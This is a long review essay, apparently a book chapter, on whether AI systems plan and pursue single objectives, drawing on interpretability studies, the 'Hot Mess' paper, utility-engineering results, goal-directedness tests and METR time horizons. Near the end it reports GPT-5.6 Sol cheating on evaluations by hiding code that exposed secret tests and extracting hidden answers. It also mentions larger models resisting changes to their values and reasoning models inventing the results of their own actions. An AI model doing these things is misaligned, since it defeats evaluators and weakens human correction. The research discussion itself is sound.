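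The probe shows that the information is there, and the two interventions show that Leela uses it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines and picks the best, as the strict definition requires. They also chose positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead, so Leela may rely on heuristics in most ordinary positions.

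### Correct moves that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, it first favours queen moves, then capturing moves, then checking moves, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the correct knight sacrifice. In many others, it ranks the correct move first in a middle layer and later ranks another move above it.

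They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and found that the look-ahead was working. But later layers increasingly favour safe play, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice. To test whether this caution was the cause, the researchers altered the network's internal state so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, so caution does help in some positions.

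Leela's network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher estimate for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network had chosen. The network could therefore score these moves correctly, but it did not use that score to choose. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective does not explain these mistakes.

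The complete engine does use the score, because its search program tries out moves and compares the results. With enough search, it recovers the solutions to forgotten puzzles. The engine is clearly an optimiser in the strict sense. The network alone looks ahead, but a habit sometimes overrides the result. Sandmann and colleagues tested the cause in only one version of the network and can't yet say exactly how the caution works inside it.

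### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a better test of planning. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Several groups have studied a recurrent network (one that carries information from each step to the next) that learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in planning program or a model of the game.

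In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues present evidence that this network plans internally. They used simple probes to find a representation of its plan that affects what it does. The way the plan develops suggests that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They also found evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

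According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the network stores its plan as future movements of the boxes across the grid and improves it over time. Extra thinking steps raise its success rate because it no longer makes greedy moves before the plan has settled. It also paces before pushing a box, which gives it more time to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains much of the mechanism that builds the plan.

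This is closer to the strict definition than the evidence from Leela, because the network makes a plan and revises it before acting. The network's objective is less clear. Finding its plan did not reveal its goal, and the 2024 study offers the network to other researchers partly so that they can learn how to identify a model's goal.

### Words chosen in advance

A language model outputs one token at a time, but it may prepare for a later one. The second line of a rhyming couplet is a good test, because a line ending in "night" usually needs different words before the rhyme than a line ending in "bright". In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed couplets. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), they found representations of the rhyming word before the model wrote it. When they changed those representations,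 the model wrote a different rhyme and also changed the words leading up to it.

The change in the earlier words is the best evidence of planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always continues 0, 2, 4, 6 with the next even number, although the model has no need to plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore counts a model as planning only if it represents a future word or concept and works backwards from it to produce a context that suits it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly separates information that is merely compatible with planning, which probes can detect, from information that affects the output, which researchers have to identify by activation patching.

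The difference affects how to interpret the results of *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), which looked for signs of future tokens in Llama and Qwen models as they generated random samples. The signs faded quickly for tokens further ahead, but became much stronger as the models' own output built up in the context. By the end, the internal state predicted nearly 80% of the variation in future tokens for Llama and nearly all of it for Qwen. Some of this may be planning, but a model that has settled into a pattern is easier to predict whether or not it is planning, as with the even numbers.

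Choosing a rhyme in advance is goal-directed on a small scale, since the chosen word guides the words before it. But it doesn't show that the model scored several possible rhymes, and the goal lasts only until the end of the line.

### Arithmetic and measurements by rule of thumb

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do basic arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an exact procedure. Each heuristic responds to a pattern, such as a number or the result falling within a certain range. For example, given 47 + 38, one heuristic might favour answers in the eighties, because the numbers are a little under 50 and 40. Another might favour answers ending in 5, because 7 + 8 is 15. Only 85 satisfies both, so the model could get the right answer even though neither heuristic adds the two numbers.

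Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The exact method is to convert both to the same unit. A model could get the same result by comparing the ratio of the numbers with the ratio of the units. The number 110 is about 92 times 1.2, but a metre is 100 times a centimetre, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Or a model could use only cruder cues, such as which number is larger and which unit is larger, but in this example those cues favour different answers.

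The models were accurate on far-apart quantities and much less accurate when the quantities were close. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in a model's preferences each explanation could predict. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths. "Close" means that the larger length is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| What the explanation uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
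|---|---|---|
| The true difference between the lengths | 69% | 2% |
| Both lengths, converted to one scale | 69% | 4% |
| The exact differences in number and in unit | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The crudest explanation fits best, especially for close comparisons. The researchers also swapped parts of the internal state between examples. Swapping the parts that matched the differences in number and unit changed the answer as predicted more often than swapping the parts that matched the converted lengths. But the second kind of swap still changed the answer as predicted more often than chance, so the models seem to represent the converted lengths to some extent. Sasaki and colleagues don't rule out other mechanisms, and their models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

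A model can use both heuristics and more general mechanisms, and further training may replace the heuristics with the general mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network apparently memorises its training examples for a long time and then suddenly starts doing well on new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a short rule.

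These findings support the view that models contain many tools. They are weaker evidence against optimisation, because a model that converted every length exactly would not be searching either, just as mergesort sorts exactly without scoring anything.

### A language model finding its way through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied maps, plans and habits together in a model that has to act. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, text pictures of grids with walls, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

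The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal state just before it began to reason. The better probe identified the contents of around 70% of the squares. On the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was worse at finding walls. The model seems to have a rough map of the grid that preserves the information most important for the task.

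Such a map can help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one, though some of these matches must be coincidences, as there are only four possible moves. A poor map can cause wrong moves even when the goal is strong, so counting them would not distinguish a bad map from a weak goal.

Another probe was designed to read the model's next ten moves all at once, so that its earlier predictions couldn't inform later ones.

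| Result of the best probe | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

After reasoning, the model's next move became easier to read, but its longer plans and the map became harder. The model may then be representing mostly that next move. The figure for five moves is far above random guessing, but random guessing is a low standard because routes often continue in a straight line, and a probe can learn this pattern.

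It is also uncertain how the model uses this information. Patching its internal state one layer at a time didn't change its choices. They changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the maps and plans have a causal role, whereas the experiments on Leela and on rhymes had established one.

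The model also had a habit that didn't serve its goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, it still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts. Three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

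### Search in written reasoning

Most of these networks are small or old by current standards. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the insides of neural networks. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They also advise caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network, which applies to every study based on probes alone.

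Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them another place to search. A model that writes down one approach, finds a fault in it and tries a second is generating options and judging them, even if no single pass through its layers does so. Sandmann and colleagues describe the network as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, much as Leela's network guides its search program. Training then makes successful chains more likely, so the model may later produce without searching some of what it first found by search.

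### What an agent must know to reach many goals

We can also infer something about what an agent contains from what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good at enough goals that take several steps must have a world model. Rodney Brooks, whose lab built the can-collecting robot Herbert, had earlier proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model.

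They assume that the agent's environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and that the agent always sees which state it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem uses three quantities:

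- **n** is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence.
- **δ** is the failure rate. For every goal of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.
- **P** is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

The theorem says that anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

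√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Sub-goals | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate world model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a button opens a hatch with some unknown probability, and a robot has to press it 100 times. The robot succeeds if it turns left first and then gets at most k openings, or turns right first and then gets more than k. If the hatch opens 70% of the time, a perfect robot turns right when k is below 70 and left when k is 70 or more. An observer who sees the robot switch at 70 can work out that the probability is about 0.7 without pressing the button. A less reliable robot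 may switch at a slightly different k, so the possible error in this estimate grows with the robot's failure rate.

The result does not extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of even a perfect agent of this kind need not contain any information about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a model with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

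### A world model without an objective

The theorem is a good argument against the idea that a general agent could be only a set of unrelated behaviours. If the behaviours succeed at many long goals, together they must contain accurate information about how the environment works. Herbert is not a counterexample, because it had only one job. The theorem doesn't strictly cover agents that can't see the whole state of their environment, which include nearly every agent in the real world.

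But the theorem doesn't show how the agent works, because it derives the world model from the policy alone. An enormous lookup table with the same policy would contain the same model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The experiments on Leela and the Sokoban network provide evidence about whether a network plans with its model, but only for those two networks.

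A world model also differs from an objective, because it can predict what would follow from each action but doesn't rank the results. Agents with different goals can use the same model, just as drivers with different destinations can use the same road map. In the theorem, the goals come from outside, and the agent has to accept a new one each time. Such an agent is highly retargetable and may have no goal when nobody gives it one.

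## Whether capable AI systems act as if they pursued one objective

AlphaGo tries to win from any position on a Go board. A raw language model, which has only learned to predict text, is much less consistent. It continues the first lines of a recipe with cooking instructions and the first lines of a ransom note with a demand for money. If it has an aim at all, the aim seems to change with the prompt. Developers then train these models to act as assistants and agents, which may give them steadier aims. There is mixed evidence on how steady those aims are, drawn from the models' mistakes, stated preferences and work on long tasks.

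### Consistent and scattered mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how advanced AI is likely to fail. Many people fear an AI that competently pursues an unintended goal. The paper considers the alternative that AI will fail as people often do, by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. For example, an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant might get distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The paper distinguishes these two kinds of failure by how consistent the errors are. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction, while one without a steady goal should go wrong differently each time.

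They put the same question to a model many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. Suppose the right answer is 10, and each of three systems gives two answers equally often:

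| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 11 and 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 7 and 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The first and third systems are always wrong by 3, but only the first is always wrong in the same direction. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related formula that compares the probabilities a model gives each option. Two other formulas gave similar results.

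The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were all reasoning models available in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing faults in real software, and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to almost every question. For the software tasks, they recorded which tests each attempted repair passed and compared the results with those of a repair that passes every test.

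On every task, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

This comparison reduces the problem of difficulty but may not remove it. On many questions, a short plausible argument might lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. Answers from long attempts would then vary more, whichever model made them. The rise across questions is also unsurprising. Harder questions cause more slips of every kind, so variance will make up a larger share of the error unless consistent errors increase just as fast.

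Unlike letting a model ramble, giving it a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, possibly because the models used the extra time to correct themselves. Averaging several attempts helped more. In the second row of the table, averaging four independent attempts would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and leave the squared bias at 9, so error-incoherence would fall from 31% to 10%. Variance fell at this rate when the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. But an agent can't average irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's files.

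### Do larger models make more consistent mistakes?

Results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy general-knowledge questions their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

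Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser was a hand-written program that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, much as the gradient program moves towards the square root of two. The networks learned to predict each step from the current position. As they then took many steps on their own, their error-incoherence rose. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but increasing the size reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

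The pseudonymous critic RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). He argues that the small networks miss the target because they lack ability, not because they have a different goal, so the experiment can't show whether a highly capable system would have the right goal. One reader of his essay still thought the experiment was some evidence that networks learn the right target before they become good optimisers. That conclusion is reasonable for this experiment, but the training examples all had the same clear objective, which is seldom true of the text and tasks used to train an assistant.

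The paper also includes a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, published in 2023. One group ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The survey mixes several meanings of "coherence". Respondents judged both how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity was a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour. A thermostat does well on the first measure because it does only one thing, while a large company does badly because it does thousands, even if few of them conflict. People also usually see a thermostat only in the conditions it was made for, not wired to an air conditioner. The survey is therefore better evidence that intelligent things are hard to describe by one simple goal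 than that they are bad at achieving their goals.

### Dynamical systems and optimisers

Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are by default dynamical systems, not optimisers. A dynamical system is one whose state changes according to a rule, such as a pendulum or the weather. A language model fits this description because each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. Developers have to train it to act as an optimiser, and the researchers doubt that this will get easier as models get larger.

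A dynamical system can also be an optimiser, however. Flint's optimising systems, including the gradient program, are all both. The claim can only be that most dynamical systems don't optimise, so a model is unlikely to optimise unless something makes it do so.

The paper puts this mathematically, claiming that optimisers of a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A set has measure zero if a random pick has no chance of landing in it, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly one half. RobertM replied, quoting Claude Opus 4.5, that the systems that write grammatical English and those that can do arithmetic also have measure zero. Language models do both, because training doesn't pick systems at random.

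This answers the mathematical claim well. The weaker claim, that turning a model into a reliable optimiser takes a lot of work, may well be true. But AI companies are already doing that work, because they want models that can solve hard problems over long periods.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

Error-incoherence measures the share of a system's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It is almost always nearly right, but virtually all of its error comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 100%. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0%, and he says a rock would count as coherent too. A reader replied that the rock doesn't matter because the paper is about highly capable systems. This is fair, but the objection doesn't apply to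 the nearly perfect model, which is highly capable.

Variation can also be deliberate. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. Someone who judged a player by how consistently she chose the same move would mistake the best strategy for confusion. A model that writes a different story each time because its user wants variety would be misjudged in the same way.

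In a reply to the essay, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested a more precise name, "cross-sample error-consistency". The author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

The study didn't measure some kinds of coherence, including whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt. This kind matters more for judging whether a model acts like an optimiser. Suppose an agent adopts a different unintended aim each time someone starts it, then pursues that aim steadily for a week. Its errors would vary between attempts, but during each week-long attempt it would behave like an optimiser. A reader doubted that such an agent would be stable, because an aim adopted at random on Monday could change again on Tuesday.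 But an agent that keeps written notes of its plans could carry its aim from one day to the next.

The same reader gave the best argument for the study's relevance. If training produces a system that is very good at achieving things but has the wrong objective, the system will usually know which action best serves that objective, and take it. Its failures should then be alike, as they were for the network that kept going to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin. Scattered failures are therefore evidence against such a system, though only weak evidence, because a model hiding its aims would avoid revealing them in a test.

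Hägele and colleagues also do not predict that consistent failures will disappear. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between the training objective and what the developers wanted. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink as models become more capable, but greater capability would not close the second. If developers reward the wrong thing, a very capable model's errors would come mostly from pursuing it.

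### One ranking behind many choices

A model's preferences indicate more directly whether it has a single objective. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one each model preferred. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

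They then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for some inconsistency:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the bracket comes to 0.71 and the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If x's average utility is 3 instead, the model should choose x about 98% of the time.

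A single utility function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin tosses would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%.

The models' preferences also took probability into account. The value a model gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the values it gave to individual candidates winning. In two-step scenarios, larger models valued a situation more if it was likely to lead to something they valued. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

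Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed.

All this is evidence of an orderly ranking, but most of it concerns what models say, not what they do. Even the test that came closest to measuring behaviour relied on answers in words. It asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the fitted utility failed to predict the rest of their answers.

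Averaging over the order of the options may also hide some inconsistency. A model that always picked the first option would choose each outcome half the time, so the method would record it as indifferent between them. Averaging helps find a preference despite this kind of bias, but it makes the preference look more stable than the model's individual answers are.

A more basic problem is that one model can produce many preference rankings. To compare the models' politics with those of real people, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the preferences of American politicians. The same weights gave different preferences depending on which politician the prompt named. The utility function fitted to a model's ordinary answers may therefore belong to its default assistant character. That character could have steady values, but a different prompt might replace them.

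Even if a model ranked outcomes with perfect consistency, that would not show that it works to bring about the ones it ranks highest. A person can always prefer sunshine to rain without trying to change the weather. Shah argued, in discussing coherence theorems, that a system can have a utility function without being goal-directed.

### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models use the abilities they have. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a low score to a clumsy agent that is doing its best. Everitt and colleagues correct for this by comparing an agent with what it could have achieved:

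goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the available blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Suppose that random pairs make a tower 15 cm high on average, and that the model can measure well enough to average 17 cm. If its towers average only 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

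To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had separately. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, the program running the test replaced a fifth of the model's moves with random ones and sometimes interrupted the model with an extract from Wikipedia.

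"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved the result but left it far below what the model could have achieved.

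The models nearly always had the right plan, and much the same models did best on every task, so this doesn't look like a hot mess. Those models also took the most measurements when asked only for a block's height. The models' behaviour is closer to what Simon called satisficing, since they stopped when the result seemed good enough. They may also have had a competing aim, in which case doing less than their best on the task wouldn't mean they lacked goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage them from measuring a block ten times.

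The study used only one simple world of blocks and goals supplied in the prompt. It excluded reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions. It therefore provides little evidence about how hard current agents try.

Arghal and colleagues found a similar mixture in the grid experiment described earlier. The model that went after useless keys also performed well when the grid was changed in ways that left the task equally hard.

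### Tasks that take a week

The best evidence that AI agents can keep to an aim is the length of the tasks they now finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures human working time, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much faster.

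A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

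An agent is unlikely to complete a long task by behaving aimlessly. Suppose it has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the whole task. It would complete 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. To succeed half the time over 1,000 steps, it must either make such mistakes less than once in 1,400 steps or notice and repair them. The 2025 paper attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The ability to adapt also distinguishes the robot that lifts a ball over a barrier from the ball that stops there.

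This is compatible with the finding that longer work leads to more scattered errors, because error-incoherence measures the share of error that is scattered, not the total amount of error. A new model might fail at a tenth of the tasks that its predecessor failed half the time, and each remaining failure might be different.

The exact horizons are uncertain. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times hardly changed the rate of doubling, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult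 for AI than tasks taking two minutes, though beyond half an hour difficulty rises steadily with length.

Agents also do worse outside such tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated time horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in real work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update also included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new tests for AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' tests useful.

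The difference may arise because most software tasks give an agent feedback when it has gone wrong. A failing test, like the slope in the gradient program, shows that the goal has not yet been reached. Without such a signal, an agent may keep working steadily in the wrong direction. Some of the persistence seen in long tasks may therefore come from the environment rather than the model.

Finishing a long task also shows only that an agent kept to that task. The same model will work on one company's database for a week and on a rival's the next, if its users ask. Unlike a raw language model, it has a single objective within each task, but it does not have one objective across all tasks as AlphaGo has across all games.

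An AI system may pursue the same general objective across separate tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The cheating was skilful and purposeful, but the aim could have been either to finish the task by any available means or to get a high score. If the aim was a high score, and if the model behaves the same way on tasks of every kind, then getting high scores is a better candidate for its single objective than anything its users asked for.

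## What could set intelligence apart from other algorithms

Optimising doesn't set intelligence apart from other algorithms. An agent that cheats on test after test may be pursuing a high score, but a car's route planner also optimises a score, and few people would call it intelligent. Better candidates include achieving many kinds of goals, learning new skills efficiently, taking on new goals, and making new tools. These are all abilities, and the philosopher Ned Block argued that no ability of this kind is enough for intelligence, because how a system produces its behaviour also matters.

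### A machine that looks up every reply

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in that time. A large team of programmers goes through all these conversations and keeps those in which one party's replies are always sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might choose those Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

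The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge types, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one is intelligent.

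Block's own explanation is that the table holds the intelligence of the people who compiled it. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The games look brilliant, but the person copying the moves contributes nothing. Block doesn't think that every machine borrows its intelligence in this way. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

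Another objection is that the table could not exist. Block puts the number of meaningful 20-word sentences at 10¹⁵, which he admits is arbitrary, and allows 100 sentences for the hour-long conversation. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing test, arguing that no machine could pass it by memorising. Block's answer to the objection is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

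His answer defends the claim about what intelligence is, but size still matters when judging a real machine. A table of sums for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, and one for every pair below ten billion needs 10²⁰. The school method of addition handles both ranges with the same rules. A pocket calculator that adds ten-digit numbers correctly therefore can't be using such a table. By the same reasoning, a system that fits in a data centre and converses well on any subject must rely mostly on more general methods. Performing well is therefore strong evidence of intelligence in machines that can exist, even if intelligence doesn't consist in the behaviour.

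Someone could build this into the definition by saying that intelligence is sensible behaviour without an explosion in the resources needed. Block points out that this definition sets a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what he was arguing for. He also thinks the condition is too weak. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in a philosopher's body could behave just like the philosopher, but he thinks it would not be intelligent. This example is less convincing than the table, which contains only results, because the simulation would contain something with the structure of the philosopher's thinking.

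*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block stipulates that every reply is sensible, so it is hard to see how an hour of conversation could reveal this lack.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, people who think language models only match patterns in text are in effect treating them as rough versions of Block's machine. They describe evidence against this view from Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in a picture or in any of several languages. When they amplified the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. A list of stored conversations has no single part that represents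 the bridge in all of them, so there would be nothing to amplify. Models also memorise some passages word for word, so a small part of what they do is lookup.

### Having a skill and learning one

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, centred his definition of intelligence on the process of learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can raise it as far as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store a good action for each of a vast number of situations in a video game and, in any new situation, copy the action for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, though it would hardly generalise at all. OpenAI's program Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game Dota 2 and beat top human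 players, but within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet thinks people overrate programs like Deep Blue because skill at chess suggests a broader ability in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn much else. The same inference fails for Deep Blue because its makers did the learning.

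He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) roughly describes this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

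For example, suppose three programs all win 80% of their games at a new card game:

| Program | What it had at the start | Practice games |
|---|---|---|
| A | General knowledge of cards | 50 |
| B | The same general knowledge | 50,000 |
| C | A complete strategy from its programmer | 0 |

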